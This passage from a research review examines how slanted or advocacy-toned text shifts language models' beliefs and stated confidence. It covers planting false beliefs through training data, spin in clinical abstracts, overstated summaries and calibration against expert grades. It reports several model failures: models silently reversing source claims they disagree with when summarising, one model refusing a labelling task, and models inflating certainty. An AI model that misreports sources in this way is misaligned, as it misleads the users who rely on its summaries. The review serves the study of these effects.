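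Claims in advocacy-toned text are at least partly warranted, so a model should find most of them plausible before training on them. "Microplastics raise the risk of heart disease" contradicts nothing basic about the world, unlike an inverse cube law of gravity. If the pattern extends to contested claims, a model should need fewer documents to adopt such a claim than an egregiously false one, and should keep to it better when challenged. The claim might also be harder to detect in the model's activations. The team trained probes to separate planted falsehoods from true statements in a smaller model. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all the planted events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before.

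This remains an inference, because nobody in the study planted a half-supported claim, and there are reasons to doubt it. The method replaces one definite answer with another, while advocacy pushes an uncertain answer towards a definite one, and a model can represent a claim as both plausible and disputed by experts. Its pretraining data may contain thousands of documents on the other side of a live dispute, but few on whether Roman concrete absorbs methane. Plausible claims also have less room to gain probability. If a model already gives a claim a probability of 0.6, that can rise by at most 0.4, and some of the rise might be justified.

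The experiments also did not vary tone while keeping everything else fixed. In one of the team's sample training conversations, the false baking temperature is described as scientifically validated and universally recognised by professionals. Text that supports a claim more directly may well also be worded more confidently, so tone could explain part of the benefit of directness.

### Random errors and coherent errors

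Consistency also matters when a model is trained from scratch. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data and coherent in the other, meaning that one false rule produced the wrong solution to every problem of a given type. Correct and incorrect solutions were equally common in both versions, so frequency could not explain any preference for the correct ones.

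The usual test compares the correct answer with one wrong answer and asks which the model finds more probable. This flatters the model when errors can take many forms. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. The correct answer wins every comparison, though the model has no preference for correctness at all. Krestnikov therefore counted all the wrong answers together:

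$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}.$$

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many wrong answers there are.

A model with 86 million parameters trained with random errors gave correct answers 59.0% of the probability. The usual comparison suggested a much stronger preference, because the model rated the correct answer as more likely than the one wrong answer in the data 87.4% of the time. The model trained with errors that followed a coherent false rule showed no preference, giving correct answers 48.8% of the probability, or 49.3% among problems whose two solutions had the same length. When the models wrote their own solutions to new problems, the one trained with random errors got 52.8% right and the one trained with coherent errors got 35.5%.

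The original explanation for this was compression. Prediction and data compression are mathematically equivalent, so a model might favour the correct system because one set of rules takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes. Krestnikov has withdrawn the evidence. In one of the two supporting experiments, going from one false rule to two raised the correct answer's success in the usual comparison from 47% to 79%, but the share stayed at 48%. In the other, the share also did not rise as the false rules took more space to store. Compression is still a possible explanation, but these experiments don't measure it.

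How predictable the errors are seems to matter more. In larger models (418 million to about 3 billion parameters), the correct share was 5 to 7 points above 50% when the wrong answers were unpredictable, but 5 to 7 points below 50% when a digit visible in the problem determined the wrong answer. In the second case, the models may have been less sure of the correct answer rather than favouring the false system, and the saved results can't separate these two explanations.

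One coherent rule was an exception to the main finding. It corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem and left the correct share at 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Coherence therefore often protects an error, but not always.

The distinction applies fairly well to science reporting. If ten journalists misread a study in ten different ways, their mistakes resemble random errors, and a model might partly filter them out. But when all ten repeat the same exaggeration from one press release, the mistake is coherent, and the training objective won't necessarily remove it. Advocacy-toned text is usually closer to the second case, because advocates for one side tend to select the same findings and draw the same conclusion.

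Frequency still matters a lot. When coherent wrong solutions made up 60% of the data, the model preferred them in 72% of comparisons, and when they made up 80%, it preferred them in 90%. These percentages measure how often the model preferred the wrong answer, not how confident it was. For example, a model that gave every wrong answer a probability of 0.6 would prefer the wrong answer in 100% of comparisons.

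These models are far smaller than any current assistant, and arithmetic has definite answers. The models also failed to filter out coherent errors in Wikipedia paragraphs where one name consistently replaced another, such as "Japan" for every "France", but those were still plain falsehoods. A one-sided set of true findings differs from a false rule, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Still, the experiments weaken the reassuring argument that training on enough text will by itself move a model towards the truth even when the slant is consistent.

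### Does it matter who is speaking?

A model that learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones would have some protection against advocates. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found signs of this in an artificial setting. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases along with questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one used only for definitions that matched the answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

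The team then trained the model on new definitions, with no questions showing which were right. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it grew with model size. In a variant where the string came with a correct definition only 95% of the time, the model relied more on the string than on whether a definition fitted the answers it had seen. If real models behave this way, they could absorb the occasional overstatements of a source with a good record along with its sound claims.

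One result doesn't fit this account. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly which person an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a string it had never seen than on those with the reliable string. They could not explain this, and they describe their datasets as toys.

Slocum and colleagues found little of the same effect in more realistic text. They rewrote their documents to cite real, respected people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none. The planted belief was equally strong in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened it on some tests, especially one that showed the model detailed technical accounts of both versions and asked which was true. But this rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the vocabulary may not be the cause.

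The two studies can both be right. In the artificial one, the string predicted perfectly which definitions were useful, and the model had thousands of examples to learn this from. The name of a respected university in a web page is a much weaker guide to whether the page is accurate. Neither study tested what happens when a credible source and a less credible one disagree about the same claim, which is normal for a contested question. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models clearly prefer the more credible source when both passages are in the same prompt.

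Style may influence training more than names do. According to Krestnikov, *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that models trained on conflicting information tend to follow the more formal and polished text. This finding and the weaker effect of everyday language suggest that calm, technical advocacy could change a model's factual answers more than alarmed advocacy does. An alarmed or soothing voice could still have more effect on a model's manner, which was the subject of Graham and colleagues' tone-only fine-tuning.

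In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed exactly which parts were false. The notices reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The original model easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy when asked, so it was able to discount them but did not do so in training. A milder label, such as "written by a supplement company", would probably do no better, though nobody has tested this.

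The effect did not appear when the training examples were conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false claim was true. Once that instruction was gone, the model gave its normal answers. The team thinks this training changed a role the model could play without changing its ordinary answers. This fits author inference, and it suggests that a developer who needs a model to know advocates' arguments might present them as a role to play. However, the test used false claims with an explicit instruction, which advocacy-toned text on the web lacks.

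### Tracing stated confidence to training examples

The studies above change the training text and observe the effect. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) instead start from a model's stated confidence and look for the training examples that influenced it. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* asks whether that confidence depends more on examples about the question or on examples merely about confidence. Their method, TracVC, needs models with public training data, such as the OLMo family.

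In Xia and colleagues' study, the model first answered a factual question and then gave a probability that its answer was correct. The researchers used a search engine that matches words to retrieve ten training examples similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a probability and the model's reply. They searched the pretraining and post-training data separately.

They then estimated the influence of each example from gradients. A gradient describes how the loss would change if one slightly changed the model's internal numbers, and each training step uses it to reduce the loss. If $g_d$ is the gradient for training example $d$ and $g_c$ is the gradient for the test question, answer and stated confidence, the influence score is

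$$\psi(d) = \frac{g_d \cdot g_c}{\|g_d\|\,\|g_c\|}.$$

The score is near 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, which means a training step on the example would also make the test response more likely. It is near 0 if the gradients are unrelated.

For every test question, the team compared each example about its content with each example about confidence. The content-over-confidence ratio is the number of comparisons the content examples won divided by the number they lost. Over five sets of questions, the ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B. Content examples therefore won about 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B and 59% for OLMo2-7B. Xia and colleagues conclude that a model may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified, and suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial wording.

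If so, confidently worded text on any subject could raise a model's stated confidence about microplastics. But the evidence is weak. Three models are too few to establish an effect of model size, and the result for OLMo2-13B depends on how it is summarized. For that model, the content examples had less influence than the confidence examples in most comparisons, but more on average.

Removing the stated confidence from the calculation also barely changed the ratios, which became 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. It could also mean that the score depends mostly on the question, the answer and the request for a probability, and only slightly on the stated confidence.

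Influence scores are also estimates, and earlier work has found that they sometimes poorly predict the effect of retraining a model without an example. The search covers only a few documents that share words with the test response, so it would miss the kind of article that matters here, one that is full of "clearly" and "proven" but never uses the word "confidence". A high score also doesn't show whether an example made the model more or less confident. To find out, someone would have to remove these confidently worded articles from the training data, retrain the model and measure its confidence.

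### Certainty as the default

A model might also become overconfident because its expressions of doubt weaken, even if its signals of certainty don't increase. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using 450 short logic puzzles. In one kind of puzzle, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say it might be. If the puzzle also rules out the red box, the model should say it is.

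The model was reliably certain when it should have been. When it should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty in 14% of cases if it answered in words, in 27% if it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% if it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The 80% figure may be somewhat inflated because the model gave its rating without first stating an answer, so a 5 could mean it was sure the puzzle had no definite answer.

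Mazzaccara and colleagues then used a separate tool to extract features, which are patterns of activity inside the model, and looked for those that pushed its next word towards "is" or "might". Expressions of certainty came by default from a broad set of features that were active in both kinds of puzzle, and no features were dedicated to them. Expressions of uncertainty depended on a small group of features that overrode this default. When the team suppressed the 20 strongest uncertainty features, correct expressions of uncertainty fell from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features changed nothing. Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of the 34 errors the model had made in words, but only 1 of the 241 errors in its numerical ratings.

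This asymmetry suggests how confident prose might affect a model. Text with few hedges rarely activates the uncertainty features, and fine-tuning on it might weaken them until the model writes "is" by default. Leaving out "may" and "suggests" would be enough, even without alarm or exaggeration. The model's stated numbers might hardly move, since they were already near the top of the scale and barely responded to the same features.

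Mazzaccara and colleagues did not trace the default to training data, however, and they studied one small model with its reasoning mode switched off. Their puzzles test whether a conclusion follows from given facts, which is easier to judge than the strength of a scientific literature. But researchers could use their method to test the idea directly by fine-tuning one copy of Qwen3-4B on hedged accounts of a set of findings and another on the same accounts without the hedges. They could then check whether the uncertainty features are weaker in the second copy.

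## Prompt experiments with slanted abstracts and overstated health claims

Showing a model slanted text in its prompt takes far fewer resources than training on it, and medical journals contain plenty of such text. Spin is reporting that makes a study's results look better than they are, often without any false statements. Authors may leave out a disappointing outcome, use causal language that the data don't support, or extend a result to patients the trial never included. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts from trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

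For example, doctors in one trial examined about 2,200 women for precancerous cervical changes, using an additional technique on half of them. They found such changes in 21.8% of the women with the technique and 19.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143). The spun abstract omits these overall rates. It emphasizes the subgroup with mildly abnormal test results, where the rates were 14.4% and 11.4%, and uses a one-sided test, which makes a small difference easier to call significant. It concludes that the technique brings a "clinically meaningful increase" in detection.

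### Recognising spin without discounting it

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models 30 spun abstracts from cancer-related trials, along with versions without the spin. Researchers in an earlier study had edited out the spin, keeping each version within 25 words of the original. They had also replaced treatment names with labels such as "treatment A", so the models could not use prior information about a drug. Each model rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

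Spin raised the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average. GPT-4o mini, for example, gave the cervical technique a 7 after the spun abstract and a 3 after the edited one. In the earlier study, spin raised the ratings of clinicians and cancer researchers by only 0.71 points. All 22 models responded more strongly to spin than these experts did.

Some difference between the two ratings is reasonable, because the edited abstracts contain results that the originals leave out. The experts' difference of 0.71 is not necessarily the right amount, but they rated the same abstracts, so the missing results can't explain why the models' ratings moved almost five times as far.

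When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Yet even the models that scored above 80% were more influenced by spin than the experts when they rated the treatments. The gap fell to 1.14 when Yun and colleagues asked the model to judge spin before rating the treatment, to 1.94 when they told it the correct verdict, and to 2.59 when they gave it its own earlier verdict.

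The remedies were less reliable on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the unspun versions of these abstracts. The initial gap was smaller, at 1.99, and a model's own verdict did not reduce it.

Spin also carried over into simplified summaries. Each model rewrote the cancer abstracts at a ten-year-old's reading level, and in three other tests a different model rated the treatment from the summary alone. Ratings were 2.47, 3.59 or 4.32 points higher for summaries of spun abstracts, depending on which model did the rating. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the summaries amplified the spin or kept it the same, and no human readers took part.

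Their models date from 2024 or earlier, but current ones show a similar gap between what they recognise and what they write. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked six recent systems whether anyone had already studied various research questions. On 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said so plainly. The rest mostly said that related papers had already done much of the research.

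In a larger set of questions, three of the systems described a cited paper as a near match 138 times when it differed from the question in several important ways. When asked to check each paper separately, they rejected 120 of those 138 descriptions and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. The papers were not chosen for spin, so the overstatement came from the models' own writing. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged papers more accurately, but their answers differed more from their judgements.

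### Summaries that claim more than the source

A summary can also turn a careful finding into an overstated one. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether a summary dropped a quantity or a limited group and wrote about a whole category, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind. ChatGPT's summary said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which extends the result from the people in the study to coffee drinkers in general.

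Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. Given a simple request for a summary, DeepSeek included one in 46 summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65 and Llama 3.3 70B in 89. Across all prompts, these three models added broad conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. As a probability, that would raise a rate of 40% to about 76%. If press officers had written the human summaries, the comparison might have favoured the models.

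Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek already drew broad conclusions more often than the original abstracts did, and this instruction widened the gap from 26 to 67 percentage points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap instead fell from 11 points to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may itself cause it, but they did not test this.

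A broader claim can be warranted, and many of the summaries kept words such as "may". The study therefore measures the scope of claims better than their certainty. For example, the claim "coffee may harm people" is broad but tentative.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured certainty itself in newer models' writing. The models rewrote single scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times* and paraphrased sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version sounded more certain. People often disagreed with each other on this, but the model's judgements matched the average human view better than a typical individual's did. The table shows the share of rewrites in which certainty rose or fell.

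| Model | Science news: rose | Science news: fell | Radiology: rose | Radiology: fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite when writing science news, so a developer can't assume that every model shifts certainty in the same direction. Repeated paraphrasing sometimes changed certainty further. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. But for scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase.

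Explicit instructions helped here, unlike in Peters and Chin-Yee's test. Asking models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original level of certainty lowered the share of altered news rewrites from 64% to 42% and made rises and falls in certainty about equally common. The instruction may have worked better because it named the property to keep.

Peters and Chin-Yee and Belem and colleagues also found different effects of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature of zero, Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty. They measured different properties in different models, so neither result gives a general rule.

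The cause of the inflation is unclear. Belem and colleagues found almost no relationship between whether models agreed with a claim and whether they strengthened it. They suggest that models may instead apply the conventions of a genre, such as the confident verbs of science journalism, which would be frequency matching. Peters and Chin-Yee point to preference training, in which raters may favour broad, confident answers. *Generics in science communication* suggests another possible cause, having found that models rated scientific conclusions, including unquantified ones, more highly than laypeople or experts did.

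### Overstated claims and weak counter-evidence

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, tested how easily models change their position on partly warranted claims. They wrote 12 health claims in three classes of four. Some were clearly false, such as the claim that 5G signals sever bonds in human DNA. Others were partly true but exaggerated, such as the claim that high doses of vitamin C "drastically shorten" a cold. The rest were broadly reasonable but worded in absolute terms, such as the claim that walking 10,000 steps a day brings "zero additional" benefit because the reduction in cardiovascular deaths levels off at around 7,500.

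Each model first rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale, then wrote a counter-claim contradicting its own position. Qi and Lerman returned the counter-claim to the model as if it came from one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. They combined each source with one of four kinds of evidence, ranging from a 24-person pilot study without a control group to a replicated randomised trial. The model then rated the original claim again. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the ratings before and after, the score is

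$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{d\,(s_1 - s_0)}{a \times e},$$

where $a$ and $e$ are the levels of authority and evidence from 1 to 4, and $d$ is $+1$ or $-1$, chosen so that movement towards the counter-claim counts as positive. Dividing by $a \times e$ gives the most weight to shifts that follow weak sources and weak evidence. A model that moved two points in all 16 combinations would average 0.54.

| Model | Clearly false | Overstated | Absolute wording |
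|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

All four models changed their ratings more on both classes of partly warranted claims than on false claims. The weakest combination, the Reddit user with the pilot study, shifted the rating in 12 of the 32 pairings of a model with a partly warranted claim, but in only 1 of the 16 pairings with a false one. Llama's rating of a claim that stretching before exercise has no benefit changed the most, moving six points from one end of the seven-point scale to the other. That can only be a reversal, but Qi and Lerman call it backfire in their appendix, meaning that the model hardened its position.

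A model that had accepted an overstated claim should become less sure of it, so moving towards a counter-claim isn't always a mistake. Qwen's counter-claims suggest that it had initially rejected the vitamin C claim but accepted the claim that a ketogenic diet makes calorie counting largely obsolete. The scores combine both kinds of movement. The descriptions of evidence also mentioned only a link between two things, not its direction, so a strong trial did not clearly support the counter-claim. Because each model wrote its own counter-claims, some models may have been given more persuasive ones than others.

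The experiment still shows that these models' positions on partly warranted claims were easy to shift. It provides less evidence about their confidence, because Qi and Lerman asked for a confidence rating each time but used it mainly to calculate how far stated confidence exceeded internal confidence. On overstated claims, Qwen's position shifted more when that excess was larger (a correlation of 0.45), while Llama showed no such pattern. Three of the four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the fourth is small, so current assistants' positions may be harder to shift.

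### When a model changes what a source claims

Models can also distort a source when it contradicts the answers they generally give. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. One version agreed with those answers and the other contradicted them. Models had to summarise the document, so a faithful summary would report the claim in either case. A model could add a separate disclaimer without losing credit.

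All 22 model versions tested were less faithful to documents they disagreed with, by 4 to 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. On safety-related content it often refused the task, which a user would notice, but some models silently reversed the claim instead. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, did this in 6% of safety-related documents after instruction tuning and 47% after preference training. Telling models to be faithful improved most of them but made 5 of 15 worse.

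The gap was near zero for frontier science questions, where the models had no confident belief. A model would therefore probably relay an advocate's account of microplastics much as written, whichever side it took. A summary should do this, but it doesn't protect the user from the slant. If training on advocacy-toned text made the model sure of one side, it might begin to soften or reverse the claims of sources on the other side. Nobody has tested this, but the effect would be harmful, and asking the model how confident it is could not reveal it.

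### From the prompt into later training sets

Text that models produce in these ways can end up in later training data. For example, a developer might collect a summary of a spun abstract from a health website without the original trial report. The available text is already somewhat slanted before any model rewrites it. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an OpenAI model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the discussion section was more cautious than the abstract. Many articles are behind paywalls while their abstracts are free, so a developer may collect only the more confident abstract. The study used only one model and journals from one publisher.

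Scientific writing may also be changing. *SciZoom* (2026) found that common hedges in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words after language models came into wide use. Models may remove hedges when researchers use them as writing aids, but changing fashions in writing could also explain the drop. None of these studies trained a model on another model's slanted output and measured the effect.

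Prompt experiments also can't measure the size of a training effect. A model asked to work with a supplied text can repeat a claim in its summary without becoming more confident that the claim is true, and most of the text's influence disappears when the text is removed. The prompt effect could also be much larger than the training effect. An abstract placed directly before a question can dominate the answer, while the same abstract in pretraining is a few hundred tokens among trillions, often alongside better accounts of the same trial.

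Training could also have a stronger effect than a prompt. Yun and colleagues reduced the effect of spin by making models look for it before answering, but ordinary training includes no such step. Slocum and colleagues found that even explicit warnings did little to stop models from learning plausible false claims. Graham and colleagues found that fine-tuning spread a slant to unrelated subjects more strongly than examples in a prompt did.

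Each pair of spun and edited abstracts describes the same trial, so the pairs would suit a training experiment that compares slanted and neutral text. Using invented treatment names would prevent what the model learned about the drugs in earlier training from affecting the results.

A model's memory of its training text can also affect its answers in a prompt experiment. Zyskind replaced the paper closest to an open research question with a less relevant one. The share of answers that obscured the fact that the question was open fell by 47 percentage points when the model did not remember the removed paper, but by only 14 when it did. A balanced abstract in the prompt may likewise do little to correct a slanted account the model learned in training.

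## Comparisons of models' stated confidence with expert gradings

Scientific panels have attached confidence grades to thousands of published statements. Researchers can hide the grades, ask a model to supply them, and count how often it agrees with the experts. This lets them test confidence on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. But the method tests existing models without changing their training text, so researchers cannot tell from a gap between a model and the experts alone what caused it.

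### Guessing the IPCC's labels

For *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment, each ending in a label from "low confidence" to "very high confidence". They removed the labels from 300 sentences and asked three models which level the climate scientists had assigned. GPT-4 did best, answering 47% correctly when its prompt included four worked examples. Three college-educated volunteers who weren't scientists averaged 36%.

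Lacombe and colleagues converted the levels to numbers from 0 to 3 so they could measure the direction of the errors. The table shows the average answer for each true label, with worked examples for the two models.

| IPCC label | Volunteers | GPT-4 | Command-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 1.46 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| Medium (1) | 1.50 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| High (2) | 1.89 | 1.88 | 2.36 |
| Very high (3) | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.55 |

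Lacombe and colleagues emphasise that all the models were overconfident about low- and medium-confidence statements. That is a fair description of Cohere's Command-XL, whose average answer was 2.18 when the true average was 1.5. GPT-4 averaged 1.60, because it also rated "very high" statements a full level too low, which largely offset its overestimates. Anyone who knows little and guesses near the middle of a scale will overrate the bottom and underrate the top, as the volunteers did. Every mistake on a "low" statement is also an overestimate, because the scale has no lower level. GPT-4 recognised only 5 of the 50 low-confidence statements, but this looks more like difficulty telling the levels apart than general overconfidence.

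The test set also contains a larger share of low-confidence statements than the IPCC's reports do. A model that had learned how rarely the IPCC uses the "low confidence" label would use it too rarely on the test and score lower.

The models probably did better because they remembered some of the IPCC's text from training. The IPCC published the first of the three reports just before GPT-3.5's training data ended, and the other two afterwards. With worked examples, GPT-3.5's average answer rose by 0.44 for each step up the IPCC's scale on the first report, but by only 0.19 on the later two. Lacombe and colleagues suspect that the model was recalling text from its training data. The reports also cover different subjects, so familiarity with physical climate science could explain some of the difference. If recall did help, the test overstates how well a model would grade a claim that no panel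 has assessed.

Later models improved only slightly. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025) reports a best score of 51% on the same dataset, from GPT-4.5-preview. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) used 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, 54% of which were labeled "high confidence" in the assessment. Given only the claim, the small open-weight model Mistral-7B chose the right level 53% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 32% of the time, both below the 54% that always answering "high" would have scored.

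Koneru and colleagues also used a score that takes account of the size of a mistake. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to level $i$ of $K$ levels and the experts chose level $y$, the ranked probability score is

$$\mathrm{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i - \mathbf{1}[y \le k]\Bigr)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y \le k]$ is 1 if the experts' level is $k$ or below and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. On a four-level scale, a model that is certain of "medium" when the experts said "low" scores 1, and a model that is certain of "very high" scores 3. Plain accuracy counts both simply as wrong. In neutral conversations, showing models the assessment's summary of the evidence generally improved both accuracy and this score.

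### Longer reasoning, evidence and search

A follow-up, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning before it labelled each of the 300 sentences. The model labelled 41.7% correctly with no reasoning, 45.0% with a small budget, 35.7% with 768 tokens, and 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. Its average rating was 6% too high with no reasoning and 21% too high with 384 tokens.

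With 300 sentences, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of more than five points either way, so the early gain could be chance. The growth in overconfidence is less likely to be chance, because it also appeared on a second dataset, the International Agency for Research on Cancer's classifications of 1,053 substances and other exposures, where the excess grew from 16% to 36%. However, the agency's groups aren't a clean scale of confidence, since one means "not classifiable" and the last means "probably not carcinogenic".

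The experiment on reasoning length used only one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering, had the best accuracy without web search (48.7%), and its average rating was only 0.07 of a level too high. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that more reasoning improves calibration, but it doesn't show that more reasoning always makes calibration worse.

With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack access to the right evidence. But the IPCC's reports are online with their confidence labels, so a model that finds the original sentence can copy its grade without judging any evidence. The team describes no check on whether the searches returned these reports.

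Lu (2025), in *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, controlled for memory more carefully by testing models on 612 IPCC conclusions with and without the passages of evidence that preceded them. The conclusions had only three confidence levels, and 55% were rated "high".

| Model | With the evidence | Conclusion and section title only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 66% | 57% |
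| o3-mini (reasoning) | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% |

Both reasoning models did better than GPT-4o, and every model did better with the evidence. Lu takes this as a sign that the models were weighing the evidence and not just recalling labels. The passages may instead have helped by hinting at the grade, because IPCC authors wrote them as summaries, with phrases such as "some studies find". Reasoning may also help more when a model has evidence to consider than when it has a single sentence, which would reconcile Lu's results with those from Gemini. This is uncertain because the two reasoning models differ from GPT-4o in other ways.

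A sentence's wording alone reveals much about its expert grading. When Lacombe and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 to label all 300 sentences at once, it refused, and after repeated requests it instead wrote a short program that looked for cues such as "very likely", "suggest" and "unlikely". The program got 40.7% right, more than the volunteers. A small language model that the team fine-tuned on labelled sentences outside the 300 got 53.7% right, more than every larger model without search.

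### Ratings of climate impacts

The comparison most relevant to the effect of advocacy is in Tamang's *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*. Tamang asked GPT models to rate their confidence in statements about the impacts of climate change taken from the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report. The models' ratings were generally higher than the IPCC's, and they rose further when the prompt told the model to act as a climate scientist.

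*CLIMATE IN THE MACHINE*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from City University of Hong Kong, reports the same pattern and explains it partly through the social amplification of risk. In this theory, news coverage and public discussion magnify some risks beyond what experts have concluded. If so, the models could have learned the exaggeration from their training text. The thesis also found that models that overestimated impacts focused more on risk in their answers than a model that did not. But this evidence comes from the models' answers, not their training data.

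The results for the scientist role are also hard to explain by author inference. If a model had learned that scientists hedge more than advocates do, acting as a scientist should have lowered its confidence. Perhaps it had learned that experts sound sure. A test of only statements about harm can't distinguish a model that exaggerates climate risk from one that rates everything highly. To tell these apart, the same models would need to rate reassuring statements with the same IPCC grades.

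### Reading the strength of clinical evidence

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, compiled a larger set of 45,134 short medical claims from six public sources and placed 20,611 of them on a four-level scale from high to very low. The study tested whether the activations of 22 open-weight models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, contained information about a claim's grade, and whether the models could state the grade when asked.

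To read the activations, Tayebi Arasteh recorded each model's internal state at the last token of a claim and trained a probe on 14,425 graded claims. The probe is a logistic regression, which gives each grade a probability based on a weighted sum of the activations. With the grades numbered from 1 to 4, the probe scores each claim by averaging the four numbers, weighted by those probabilities:

$$s = p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4.$$

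On 3,093 new claims, this score had a median rank correlation of 0.37 with the assigned grades. The median AUROC for separating each grade from the others was 0.718, where 0.5 is chance.

The models' stated grades were almost unrelated to the experts' grades. The median rank correlation was −0.03 when the prompt contained no examples and 0.08 when it contained eight. Median accuracy was about 22%, compared with 47% for the probe. The comparison excludes six models that could not give usable grades without examples.

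The accuracy gap is less meaningful than it sounds because the probe had a considerable advantage. It had learned from thousands of labelled claims how common each grade was, and 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims were "low". Always answering "low" would score 48.5%, slightly better than the typical probe. The correlations are more informative, because a model that merely tended to give higher labels could still have put the claims in the right order.

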